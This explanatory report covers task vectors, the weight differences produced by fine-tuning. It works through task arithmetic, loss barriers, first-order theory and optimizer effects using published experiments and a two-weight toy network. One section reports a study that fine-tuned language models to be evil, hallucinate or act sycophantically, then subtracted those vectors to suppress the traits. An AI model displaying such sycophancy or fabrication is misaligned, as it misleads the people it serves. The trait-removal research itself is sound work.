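# Task vectors and the base model: what a difference between two sets of weights means

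## What is a task vector, and what could it mean for it to depend on its base model?

A task vector is the list of changes that fine-tuning makes to a neural network's weights. Each entry is a weight's value after fine-tuning minus its value before. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro et al., 2022) introduced the term and showed that adding a task vector to a model's weights, or subtracting it, can strengthen or weaken an ability without further training. The method works well mostly when all the models involved come from the same pretrained model. This limits which models can be combined, and it also raises the question of how much a task vector's meaning depends on the model it came from.

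### Weights, bases and the subtraction

The weights of a network are a long list of numbers. The NTIA, a US government telecommunications agency, defines them as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to inputs. The weights produce an output only through an architecture, which is the rule that turns the list into a function. It fixes which weights multiply which quantities, in what order, and what happens to the results on the way to the output. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) lists open language models that are commonly combined, and these have between half a billion and 405 billion weights. A network with two weights is enough to show most of the ideas, though. It multiplies a number x by a first weight w₁ and then by a second weight w₂, which gives w₂·w₁·x. With the weights (1, 1) it returns its input unchanged.

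Loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are on some set of examples, and training means changing the weights in small steps that lower the loss. Developers of large models usually train in stages. Pretraining uses a very large and general body of data and gives the model broad abilities. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller set of examples with a narrower purpose, such as recognising traffic signs. The pretrained weights from which fine-tuning starts are the base model, or base for short. If θ_base stands for those weights and θ_ft for the weights after fine-tuning, the task vector is

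τ = θ_ft − θ_base

and to use it is to compute

θ_new = θ + λτ

where λ, the scaling coefficient, is a single number that sets how far to move. Ilharco and colleagues picked λ by checking results on held-out data. If θ is the base and λ is 1, the formula simply gives back the fine-tuned model. A smaller λ goes part of the way, and a negative one goes in the opposite direction.

Suppose the two-weight network has (1, 1) as its base, and fine-tuning on examples where the right answer is 2.25 times the input takes it to (1.5, 1.5). The task vector is then (0.5, 0.5). Adding half of it to the base gives (1.25, 1.25), a network that multiplies its input by about 1.56, a little less than 1.625, the halfway point between 1 and 2.25. Subtracting the whole task vector (λ = −1) gives (0.5, 0.5), which multiplies the input by 0.25. So even in this small network, the function does not change linearly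 as the weights move along a straight line.

The θ in the second formula has no subscript. Ilharco and colleagues state the formula for any weights of the same architecture, and the addition can be computed for any list of numbers of the right length, but that doesn't guarantee that the resulting model is useful. In all their experiments, they combined only models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, and they named this as a limitation.

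In this report, a task vector is a difference between two sets of weights, but the name has a second use. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, studied language models that pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. They copied the model's internal state at one position, partway through its layers, and inserted it into a run that had no examples. The model kept around 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy it had with the examples. They called the copied state a task vector too, and acknowledged in a footnote that they were reusing a term coined for weights. Later work such as *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) keeps this usage. This second kind of task vector consists of activations, the temporary values a network computes while processing one input. It is only as long as one layer is wide,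 and making it requires no fine-tuning.

### Barriers and basins

Two models can both be good and still have a bad model halfway between them. The loss barrier measures how bad. For two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂, the mixtures (1−α)θ₁ + αθ₂, with α running from 0 to 1, form the straight line from one to the other. With L for the loss, the barrier is the largest value along that line of

L((1−α)θ₁ + αθ₂) − [(1−α)L(θ₁) + αL(θ₂)]

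The term in square brackets is what the loss would be if it changed evenly from one end to the other, and the barrier is the largest amount by which the actual loss exceeds that value.

Suppose the two-weight network should output its input unchanged. Its loss at x = 1 is the distance between the output and the right answer, |1 − w₂w₁|. The weights (1, 1) are perfect, and so are (−1, −1), because the two minus signs cancel. Their midpoint, (0, 0), always outputs zero, so the loss there is 1, and so is the barrier. The weights (1.25, 0.8) are also perfect, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The midpoint between them and (1, 1) is (1.125, 0.9), which multiplies the input by 1.0125, so the barrier is 0.0125. All three perfect networks compute the same function, so the two barriers differ only because of where the weights sit. The barrier between perfect networks has no upper limit. Between (10, 0.1) and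 (0.1, 10), for example, the midpoint multiplies its input by about 25.5. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) uses a network of this kind to show how straight lines can fail, and proves that for a class of multi-layer networks the barrier between two solutions can be arbitrarily large.

When the barrier is close to zero, the two models have linear mode connectivity (a "mode" is a solution found by training). The idea in this form goes back to *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues asked whether two copies of one network, trained on the same data in different random orders, end up in the same place. They tested 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the two and counted a pair as connected if the error rose by less than 2 percent.

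Papers differ on what to measure the rise from. Frankle and colleagues subtract the mean of the losses at the two ends, and Song and Zheng subtract the worse of the two. The formula above, which subtracts a sliding mix of the two, is the one in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024). The choice makes no difference when the ends have equal loss, and *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) limits its definition to pairs whose losses are about equal. The choice does matter on the line from a base to its own fine-tuned version, because the base usually does the task badly. The sliding mix is therefore better for task vectors. If the loss on the task falls evenly from 1.0 at the base to 0.2 after fine-tuning, the sliding mix gives a barrier of zero, but subtracting the mean of the ends, 0.6, gives a barrier of 0.4 at the base itself, even though the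 loss never rises along the line.

A basin is a region of low loss whose models are linearly connected to one another. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, criticized the literature for often using the word loosely for any area of fairly low loss, and proposed a formal definition. They define a basin as a convex set of weights, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The loss stays, on average, close to a common value inside the basin and is clearly higher just past its edge. The definition requires straight lines because earlier work had found that a curved path of low loss can join practically any two trained solutions. If curves counted, practically all good models would share one basin, and the word would not distinguish between them. A basin also depends on which loss is measured, so two models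 may share a basin for photographs of cars but be in separate ones for handwritten digits.

These notions bear on task vectors through some simple algebra. Suppose two models come from one base and have task vectors τ₁ and τ₂. The midpoint between them is θ_base + ½τ₁ + ½τ₂, which is what one gets by adding both vectors to the base with λ = ½. A barrier between the two fine-tuned models is therefore a fact about the sum of their task vectors. The case of a foreign base is different. If τ comes from base A and someone adds it to base B, the result is

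θ_B + (θ_A,ft − θ_A)

which is the fourth corner of a parallelogram whose other three corners are trained models. No one trained the fourth, and it does not in general lie on a line between any two of the others, so measuring barriers between the three known corners does not settle how it will behave.

### What "meaning" could refer to

Someone who asks what a task vector means could be asking at least three different questions, and answering one doesn't necessarily answer the others.

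One sense is the functional effect of adding the vector, which is the change in a model's outputs or internal activations that follows from the change in its weights. For an input x, this is the difference between f(x; θ + λτ) and f(x; θ), where f is the function that the architecture computes. Because θ appears in both terms, the effect is strictly a property of the vector and the model together, and the empirical question is how much it varies as the model changes. Ilharco and colleagues had this sense in mind when they described their vectors as tools for steering models.

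Another is what the vector reveals about the training that produced it. Here nobody needs to add it to anything. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, work out what the list contains for a single linear layer under plain gradient descent:

τ = −Σ η_t g_tᵀ x_t

At each training step t, x_t is the input to the layer, g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and η_t is the step size. The task vector is the sum of these products over all steps. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) reports a related result for whole networks. After one pass of gradient descent that uses all the data at once, the task vector is exactly the negative gradient of the loss at the base, multiplied by the step size. Further passes add a deviation that shrinks with the square of the step size. On this account, a task vector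 is a record of learning in one particular network, and x_t and g_t would have been different in another.

The remaining sense concerns whether a vector has anything in common with vectors from other models, for example when two laboratories fine-tune unrelated models to recognise satellite images. The two lists of changes often cannot be compared directly, because they may differ in length, and even at equal length the same position may not do the same job in both. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) instead compared the effects of the changes. They took six models that score how well an image fits a piece of text, fine-tuned them on eight tasks, and recorded how each fine-tuning changed the scores for a fixed set of images and phrases. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Different models trained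 on the same task agreed at 0.47 on average, and one model trained on different tasks at 0.23. The separation holds only on average (two satellite-image tasks agreed at 0.57), but it suggests that vectors can have something in common that their entries do not show.

### Three readings of the dependence

What, then, does the need for a common base indicate? There are three candidate answers, and they lead to different expectations about experiments.

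The simplest reading, the self-contained one, is that the vector carries the task by itself. Ilharco and colleagues wrote that task vectors "encode the information necessary to do well on a given task", which, taken literally, supports this reading. If it is right, a task vector added to another base of the same architecture should still help with its task, though perhaps less than on its original base and perhaps only after a new search for λ. Complete failure on a good base would be strong evidence against it.

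On the exact-base reading, a task vector has meaning only together with the base that was subtracted to produce it, much as a list of corrections by page and line is useful only with one edition of a book. Son and colleagues come close to this view when they write that fine-tuned expertise is "tied to the parameterization of the original model". Their formula gives it some support, since every term is derived from the original model's activity. But they don't adopt the strict version, because the rest of their paper is about converting task vectors for use in other models. The strict version implies that a vector should fail even on a model closely related to its base, such as the same model after a little more pretraining.

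The shared-frame reading lies between these. On this reading, a task vector has meaning relative to a coordinate system and a region, and several bases may share both. Models share a coordinate system if a given position in the list of weights plays the same role in each. This isn't guaranteed, since reordering a network's hidden units changes the list but not the function. Models share a region, roughly, if they lie in the same basin, or close enough together that the same step has a similar effect. Song and Zheng describe task vectors as "relative displacements within a shared reference frame", and *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) says that vectors for different tasks are comparable because they share a starting point. Park and Cho go furthest, calling the restriction "a property of the coordinates rather than of the knowledge". If this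 reading is right, an unchanged vector should work on some bases other than its own and fail on others, and a suitable conversion should make it work where only the coordinates differ.

In practice, authors switch between these readings. Shortly before their remark about reference frames, Song and Zheng write that a task vector "remains meaningful when extracted from its original context", which suggests the vector is self-contained, but they then add that it must be applied to "compatible base models". How far a task vector depends on its base therefore rests largely on what makes another base compatible.

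## What does adding and subtracting task vectors achieve when the base model is shared?

A task vector is certain to be compatible only with the base model it came from, and most of the evidence for task arithmetic comes from that case. Ilharco and colleagues established the approach in December 2022 by subtracting vectors to remove abilities, adding them to combine abilities, and using three vectors to approximate a fourth.

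Their image experiments used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text and so can sort pictures into any named categories. They fine-tuned it separately on eight tasks: car models, textures, scenes, traffic signs, two sets of satellite images and two sets of digits. The classification layer, which CLIP builds from the category names, stayed fixed. Fine-tuning therefore added no weights, and they could compute the difference between each fine-tuned model and the base weight by weight.

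### Subtracting a vector

Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a task's vector from the base model to make it worse at that task. They tried values of the scaling factor λ up to 1 and kept the largest one that preserved at least 95 percent of the base's accuracy on ImageNet, a large general set of photographs that served as the control. With ViT-L/14, the largest of their three CLIP models, average accuracy on the eight target tasks fell from 64.8 to 19.0 percent, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5 to 72.9 percent.

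The loss on ImageNet is small partly because the selection rule would have rejected a λ that did more damage. The informative number is therefore how far accuracy on the target task falls within that limit. It needs a comparison, because any change to the weights might hurt accuracy on traffic signs more than on ImageNet. Ilharco and colleagues therefore also subtracted random vectors, rescaled so that each layer had the same overall length as that layer of the task vector. This also left ImageNet accuracy at 72.9 percent, but accuracy on the target tasks fell only to 60.9 percent, a drop of about 4 points compared with about 46 for the task vector.

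This rules out the size of the change and its distribution over the layers as explanations for the effect, so the direction matters. The test is fairly easy to pass, though, since a random direction in a space with so many dimensions is unlikely to have much to do with any task. Subtracting the vector of some *other* task would be a stricter control. Ilharco and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model to get the answers wrong, which cut target accuracy to 3.9 percent but ruined the model, leaving ImageNet accuracy at 16.3 percent.

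Results on individual tasks vary considerably around the averages. Accuracy on scenes fell only from 68.3 to 50.8 percent, while accuracy on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) fell from 76.4 to 2.7 percent. Guessing among the ten digits would give about 10 percent. A model that scores well below that must still be using some information about which digit it sees, so "forgetting", the usual name for this operation, may not be quite the right word for what happens on MNIST.

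The same method worked on text. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, on online comments with high toxicity scores, then subtracted the resulting vector from the base. The share of a thousand generated passages that a classifier flagged as toxic fell from 4.8 to 0.8 percent. Perplexity on ordinary text, which measures how badly a model predicts it, rose from 16.4 to 16.9, again the most the selection rule allowed. A random vector changed neither number. The effect was much weaker in GPT-2 Small, where the toxic share fell from 3.7 to 2.5 percent, and a random vector lowered it to 3.2.

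### Adding several vectors

For addition, Ilharco and colleagues summed the vectors of several tasks and multiplied the sum by a single λ. They divided the result's accuracy on each task by the accuracy of the model fine-tuned for that task alone, so that 100 percent means no loss compared with keeping a separate specialist for each task. Pairs of vectors reached 98.9 percent on average. The best model built from all eight reached 91.2 percent. Training one model on all eight tasks together reached 99.4 percent, so addition gives up some accuracy in exchange for needing no further training and no access to the original data. (It also works less well when fine-tuning used a high learning rate.)

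They then tried six public versions of T5-base, a text model, that other people had fine-tuned for tasks as different as summarising news and judging film reviews. Adding the vectors in pairs kept 96.7 percent of the individual fine-tuned models' performance. In another experiment, they fine-tuned T5 models on four language tasks themselves, then searched 427 public checkpoints for a vector that would improve each model further. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6. The gain is small for such a large search, but it is notable that a vector from someone else's fine-tuning could help at all.

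Ilharco and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between task vectors and found most pairs close to orthogonal, which means a cosine near zero. The main exceptions were tasks with something obvious in common, such as the two satellite datasets, or the digits and the traffic signs (many of which have numbers on them). Ilharco and colleagues speculated that orthogonality lets the vectors combine with little interference. Song and Zheng make a stronger claim, that addition "relies critically" on task knowledge occupying roughly orthogonal subspaces.

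The two-weight network shows that orthogonality can't be the whole explanation. Its base is (1, 1), and the vectors (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) are exactly orthogonal. Adding either one alone raises the network's multiplier from 1 to 1.5. If their effects added up, adding both would raise it to 2, but the resulting network (1.5, 1.5) multiplies by 2.25. The vectors share no nonzero entries, yet the effect of each depends on the other because the network multiplies the two weights together. Addition requires a property of the function the network computes. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, state this property as a condition "around θ₀", the base. On inputs from one task, adding the sum should have the same effect as adding that task's vector alone, and on unrelated inputs the model should behave like the base.

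### Analogies

The third operation uses analogies between tasks. If A is to B as C is to D, then τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A) should approximate the task vector for D, even if nobody has fine-tuned a model on D.

Ilharco and colleagues used task vectors to judge the sentiment of Yelp reviews without any labelled Yelp reviews. They started from a vector for sentiment on Amazon reviews, added a vector from plain language modelling on Yelp text, and subtracted the matching one for Amazon text. They also did the reverse, from Yelp to Amazon. The method improved accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points over a model fine-tuned on the other site's labelled reviews. The gains were modest, but there was little room for more. In the best case, T5-base on Amazon reviews, accuracy rose from 90.8 to 92.7 percent, and training on labelled Amazon reviews would have given 93.2.

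The image analogies look more impressive, but their baselines are weaker. One set used photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object, combining vectors for sketched dogs, real lions and real dogs to produce one for sketched lions. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.4 points over the unmodified base model, about as much as from collecting a hundred or so labelled examples. Nearly all the gain was on sketches. With the smallest CLIP model, accuracy on one group of sketches rose from 71.2 to 78.2 percent, while accuracy on the corresponding photographs stayed at 86.1 percent. Some of this gain may come from the sketched-dog vector alone, which could improve the model's accuracy on sketches in general.

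Another test used pictures of kings, queens, men and women. For each category, vectors from the other three raised accuracy from zero to between 30 and 100 percent, depending on the category and the model. The starting point of zero is artificial. CLIP can already recognize kings, so Ilharco and colleagues relabelled all four categories "something" to simulate a new concept. A model that had only learned to answer "something" for any picture of a person would also do well. They also compared the result with the base model, not with the queen vector alone. The sentiment results are less striking but seem to be better evidence that the full combination improves on a single vector.

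### How much of the base is in the result?

All these edits add and subtract whole sets of weights, so each one can be rewritten as a weighted sum of the base and the fine-tuned models. For n added vectors, replacing every τ_i by θ_i − θ₀ gives

θ₀ + λΣτ_i = (1 − nλ)θ₀ + λΣθ_i

The coefficients on the right always sum to 1. If λ = 1/n, the base's coefficient is zero and the result is the plain average of the fine-tuned models. With two vectors this happens at λ = 0.5, the top of the range (0.3 to 0.5) that Ilharco and colleagues found close to optimal in many cases. With eight vectors, plain averaging would need λ = 0.125, and at λ = 0.3 the base's coefficient is −1.4.

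| Operation | Same result, written with whole models | Coefficient of the base |
|---|---|---|
| Add two vectors, λ = 0.5 | ½θ₁ + ½θ₂ | 0 |
| Add eight vectors, λ = 0.125 | average of the eight models | 0 |
| Add eight vectors, λ = 0.3 | −1.4θ₀ + 0.3Σθ_i | −1.4 |
| Analogy, λ = 1 | θ_C + θ_B − θ_A | 0 |
| Subtract one vector, λ = 1 | 2θ₀ − θ_ft | 2 |

The combined model contains exactly one copy of the base, despite the coefficient of −1.4. Each fine-tuned model is the base plus a change, so eight of them, each scaled by 0.3, contribute 2.4 copies of the base, and the −1.4 reduces that to one. If the eight task vectors have equal lengths and are orthogonal, the combined model is also closer to the base than any of the fine-tuned models is. The sum of the vectors is then √8 times as long as one of them, and scaling it by 0.3 gives about 0.85 of one vector's length. Under the same assumptions,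 plain averaging would put the combined model only 0.35 of a vector's length from the base, which helps to explain why a larger λ can work better.

The base model cancels out of the analogy only when λ = 1, and that value did not give the best results. In the experiments with sketches, Ilharco and colleagues also gave each vector its own coefficient. The best values averaged 0.32 for the two added vectors and 0.28 for the subtracted one, which leaves the base with a coefficient of 1 − 0.32 − 0.32 + 0.28 = 0.64.

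Subtracting a task vector scaled by λ from the base gives (1 + λ)θ₀ − λθ_ft, so for any positive λ the base has a coefficient above 1 and never cancels. Someone without the base can still average fine-tuned models, but can't subtract a task vector.

Whatever the coefficients, adding and subtracting n task vectors can only produce models on an n-dimensional flat surface through the base, in a space with millions or billions of dimensions. In *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the best models for several tasks lie on that surface. They added the vectors of nine image tasks, then trained the combined model a little further on the held-out data normally used to choose λ. Average accuracy rose by 17.7 points with one of the CLIP models. When they kept only the part of the change that lay within the surface, the gain disappeared (−0.04 points), so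 the improvement depended on leaving the surface. On the image tasks, even training the unmodified base on this held-out data beat simple addition with well-chosen coefficients, although starting from the combined model was better still.

### Newer language models

The original text experiments used models that are now small and old, and the tasks were mostly well separated. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested a less controlled case. For each of four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights, they took twelve fine-tuned versions that the public had uploaded for many different purposes. They combined subsets of these and tested the results on 16 benchmarks.

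Only a quarter of the individual fine-tuned versions beat their own base model on average accuracy. Combining all twelve versions beat the base for all four models, by about 1 percent on average. Of the six methods compared, only the oldest gave such gains reliably. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, only 13 percent of the pairs tested, and none of the larger combinations, did better than the best single fine-tuned version.

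Their software divides the sum of the vectors by their number, so at λ = 1, the value they used, task arithmetic is plain averaging and the base cancels. Accuracy hardly changed for λ between 0.1 and 1.9, and fell clearly only at 10. When they switched the division off, accuracy dropped quickly as λ grew. This fits the estimate from the earlier algebra section well, since Hitit and colleagues found these vectors to be nearly orthogonal too. If the vectors are equally long, averaging twelve of them moves the model by about 0.29 of one vector's length, while summing them moves it by about 3.5. The averaged models are stable and improve little, probably because they barely move from the base.

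Subtraction also works on newer models, though it has drawbacks. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, compared ordinary task vectors with their own method. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on responses that displayed a bad trait (evil, hallucination or sycophancy), subtracted the vector, and then prompted the edited model to show the trait anyway. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100. On Llama, the score for evil fell from 95 to 9, hallucination from 98 to 26 and sycophancy from 92 to 32. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, stayed within two points of its original 77.1 percent.

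Subtracting all three vectors together worked much less well. Llama's GSM8K accuracy fell to 32.9 percent, and its hallucination score was 45, worse than when Perin and colleagues subtracted the hallucination vector alone. Qwen lost only about 4.5 points on GSM8K. It is unclear why the two models differ so much, but vectors that share a base can evidently still interfere with each other when combined.

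### What cancels, and what doesn't

The base term cancels in a plain average, but this does not show that models without a common base can be averaged. The algebra assumes that every θ_i contains the same θ₀. Only the separate θ₀ term cancels, while the copies inside the fine-tuned models remain.

To see this, let each model have its own base, b_i, so that θ_i = b_i + τ_i. The plain average is then

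average of the b_i + average of the τ_i

With a common base, the first term is that base, which is a working model. With unrelated bases, it is an average of unrelated pretrained models, which may be useless. Suppose someone fine-tunes the two-weight network (1, 1) on two tasks and gets (1.1, 1.1) and (1.2, 1.2), which multiply their inputs by 1.21 and 1.44. The average, (1.15, 1.15), multiplies its input by about 1.32, a sensible compromise. Now suppose the second model started from the base (−1, −1) and ended at (−1.2, −1.2). It computes the same function as before, but the average is now (−0.05, −0.05), which multiplies its input by 0.0025. Averaging works here only when the models share a base, even though the base doesn't appear in either calculation.

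The same goes for analogies. With separate bases, θ_C + θ_B − θ_A becomes

(b_C + b_B − b_A) + (τ_C + τ_B − τ_A)

and the first bracket is a working pretrained model if all three bases are the same, but has no particular reason to be one otherwise. Cancellation therefore makes it unnecessary to have the base's weights at hand, and says nothing about whether the models can have different origins.

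The experiments of Ilharco and colleagues don't settle that either, because they performed arithmetic "only on models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained initialization". They named this as a limitation, and it also applies to the public T5 checkpoints, which they selected for compatibility. They mentioned early work that might relax the restriction.

Still, their results count somewhat against the strictest exact-base reading, which holds that a vector should fail on any model except the base it came from. When two vectors are added, the second in effect acts on a model that the first has already changed, and it still works. The search through 427 checkpoints added the vectors to models already fine-tuned for something else, and the best of them helped slightly. So a task vector can work on a model that differs at least somewhat from its base, as long as that model was fine-tuned from the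 same base.

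## Why does a task vector have a predictable effect close to its base?

Calculus explains why a task vector usually still works after another vector has shifted its base slightly, and why it should stop working after a larger shift.

### The first-order account

For a small enough change in its weights, a network's output changes roughly in proportion. Write θ₀ for the base and ∇f(x; θ₀) for the gradient of the output there, which is a list of how fast the output for input x changes as each weight changes. Then

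f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇f(x; θ₀)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The approximation leaves out every term that contains a product of two or more entries of τ. Such terms shrink faster than τ does.

If the formula were exact, the effects of two task vectors would add together. The formula gives the effect as a product of two lists, the task vector and one that comes from the base.

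In the two-weight network, which computes w₂·w₁·x, the gradient is (w₂x, w₁x), or (x, x) at the base (1, 1). The formula predicts that the vectors (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) each raise the multiplier by 0.1, so adding both should give 1.20x. The network computes 1.1 × 1.1 × x, or 1.21x. With the longer vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the prediction is 3x and the true output is 4x. The vectors are ten times as long, but the error is a hundred times as large, rising from 5 percent of the predicted change to 50 percent.

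There is another way to read the missing 0.01. Adding (0, 0.1) to the base (1, 1) raises the multiplier by 0.10. Adding it to (1.1, 1), where the other vector has already acted, raises the multiplier from 1.10 to 1.21, which is 0.11. The interaction between two vectors is the same thing as the change in one vector's effect when the other shifts the base. This is true of any network, because the interaction can always be written as

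[f(θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) − f(θ₀ + τ₁)] − [f(θ₀ + τ₂) − f(θ₀)]

The first bracket is the effect of τ₂ on the shifted base, and the second is its effect on the original base. So whenever the combined effect of two vectors equals the sum of their separate effects, one of them has the same effect on a slightly different base. On a base further away, the gradient can be quite different. At (1, 3) it is (3x, x), so the vector (0.1, 0) raises the multiplier by 0.3 instead of 0.1.

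### How training fills in the numbers

The base's gradient also helps to determine the task vector itself. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, extend the result that one pass (an epoch) of gradient descent on all the data at once gives

τ = −η∇L(θ₀)

where L is the loss on the task and η the step size. Combining this with the first-order formula gives the change in that loss when someone adds τ to the base:

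τ·∇L(θ₀) = −η‖∇L(θ₀)‖²

If a task vector is a single gradient step from base A, it equals −η∇L(θ_A). Adding it to A changes the loss on the data that produced it by −η‖∇L(θ_A)‖², to first order. This change can't be positive, so a short enough vector lowers the loss unless the gradient was zero. Adding the same vector to a different base B changes the loss by −η∇L(θ_B)·∇L(θ_A), to first order, which can have either sign because it is a product of two different gradients.

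For instance, suppose the task is to output 2.25 for the input 1, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. At (1, 1) the gradient is (−1.25, −1.25), so one step gives the task vector (0.125, 0.125) and an output of about 1.27. For the same task, the base (1, 3) starts with an output of 3. Its gradient is (2.25, 0.75), so its task vector is (−0.225, −0.075). Adding the first base's task vector to the second base raises the output to about 3.52, further from the target, because the first base's output was too low and the second's was too high.

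With more epochs, gradient descent takes each new gradient at the point the weights have reached. In the example from (1, 1), the second step adds about 0.111 to each weight instead of 0.125, because the output is now closer to the target. Zhou and colleagues work out what this does to addition. They compare the sum of separately trained task vectors, scaled by λ, with joint training on all the tasks at step size λη. After one epoch the two models are identical. After more epochs,

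θ_sum = θ_joint − λη²Σ_t s_t + terms of order η³

For two epochs, s_t is ∇²L_t(θ₀) multiplied by r_t = λΣ_u∇L_u(θ₀) − ∇L_t(θ₀). The Hessian ∇²L_t, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how task t's gradient changes as the weights move. r_t is the difference between the scaled joint gradient and task t's own gradient. Further epochs add more products of the same form. Adding task vectors therefore differs from joint training to the extent that the loss is curved and the tasks' gradients point in different directions.

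On seven image tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that the first epoch contributed the largest share of the total gradient length, though less clearly for textures and for one of the satellite datasets. The gradients of the first five epochs all had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient. Adding task vectors from models trained for one epoch also gave about the same accuracy as adding those from fully trained models. These results suggest that the gradient near the base largely sets the task vector's direction. They don't show that the exact result applies, because practical training uses small batches and takes many steps per epoch. Crisostomi leaves the extension to such training for future work.

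A different approximation describes the end of training. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, start from the fact that the gradient is zero at a minimum of the loss. If g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss at the base, the gradient after moving by τ is about g + Hτ, and setting this to zero gives

τ ≈ −H⁻¹g

The vector is therefore long in directions where the loss is nearly flat and short where it curves steeply. On an exactly quadratic loss, k small steps of gradient descent give −[I − (I − ηH)ᵏ]H⁻¹g, where I is the identity matrix. This equals −ηg for one step and approaches −H⁻¹g as the number of steps grows. Both formulas use only quantities measured at the base.

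The second formula needs stronger assumptions. Fine-tuning must reach a nearby minimum, and H must be positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. The condition on H is doubtful for a network with far more weights than training examples, where many directions are likely to be flat. The approximation can also fail quickly, even in the two-weight network. For a target output of 1.1, the formula predicts that each weight grows by 0.053, and the correct increase is 0.049. For a target of 2.25, it predicts 1.67, and the correct increase is 0.5.

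### What the optimizer changes

Most fine-tuning uses Adam or its variant AdamW, not plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. On the first step, this ratio is 1 or −1 for practically every weight, whatever the gradient's size. At the base (1, 3) above, gradient descent moves the first weight three times as far as the second, while Adam moves both the same distance. The task vector is therefore not proportional to the gradient under Adam. Zhou and colleagues say their theory doesn't strictly apply in this case, but they expect the intuition to hold.

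Part of the argument still holds for Adam. Its first step moves every weight against its own gradient, so to first order it lowers the loss on its own base. This depends only on the signs of the gradient, which one method for translating task vectors to other bases also relies on. AdamW also shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, so a small part of an AdamW task vector is a negative copy of the base, unrelated to the task.

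The learning rate matters as well. Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the usual eight image tasks and found that a tenfold higher learning rate, for the same number of steps, made the task vectors five to seven times as long. Using the higher rate for just one task reduced the average accuracy of simple addition from 70.4 to 63.6 percent with the smaller model they tested. A sum of orthogonal vectors points mostly along the longest. If one of two such vectors is six times as long as the other, their sum has a cosine of 0.99 with the long one and 0.16 with the short one.

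Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Meets Task Interference*, changed only the optimizer, comparing AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices. A matrix acts on its input along a set of independent directions, each with its own strength (a singular value), and Muon makes these strengths nearly equal in every update. With CLIP ViT-B/32, the models fine-tuned with Muon and with AdamW differed by only 0.23 points in average accuracy on their own tasks. After the task vectors were added, the Muon version scored 75.3 percent and the AdamW version 70.3 percent. With the two larger CLIP models, Muon scored 3.4 and 3.8 points higher than AdamW after addition.

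They also used the first-order formula to estimate how strongly each vector acts on images from other tasks. With AdamW, a vector for satellite images acted on photographs of house numbers about as strongly as on satellite images (a ratio of 1.01). With Muon the ratio fell to 0.67. So two vectors can come from the same base and the same data, do equally well on their own task, and still behave differently in a sum, because a task vector also depends partly on the optimizer.

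### Effects that stay on their own task

It would be convenient if fine-tuning always stayed close enough to the base for the first-order formula to hold. Some researchers had suggested that this was why task arithmetic works. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested the idea by replacing CLIP with its own linear approximation at the base,

f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇f(x; θ₀)

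and using the ordinary task vectors in it. If fine-tuning were really linear, this should have changed almost nothing. Instead, accuracy on single tasks fell considerably, and so did accuracy after addition. They then trained new task vectors directly in the linear approximation, which they called linearized fine-tuning. The table gives their results for ViT-B/32, whose unmodified base scores 48.4 percent on the eight tasks.

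| Model and vectors | Accuracy after adding eight vectors | As a share of single-task accuracy | Target accuracy after subtracting a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, ordinary vectors | 71.4% | 76.5% | 24.0% |
| Linear approximation, ordinary vectors | 57.1% | 81.9% | 14.8% |
| Linear approximation, vectors trained in it | 76.5% | 85.4% | 10.9% |

The second row is odd at first sight. The linear approximation is a worse model, but it loses a smaller share of its accuracy when vectors are added, and subtraction removes more of the target ability. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues concluded that task arithmetic depends on something other than linearity, and called it weight disentanglement. A network has this property, for a given base and set of task vectors, if

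f(x; θ₀ + Σ_t λ_tτ_t) = Σ_t g_t(x; λ_tτ_t) + g₀(x)

where each g_t is zero for every input outside task t, and g₀ is zero for every input inside any of the tasks. Put simply, each vector changes the outputs for its own task's inputs and no others.

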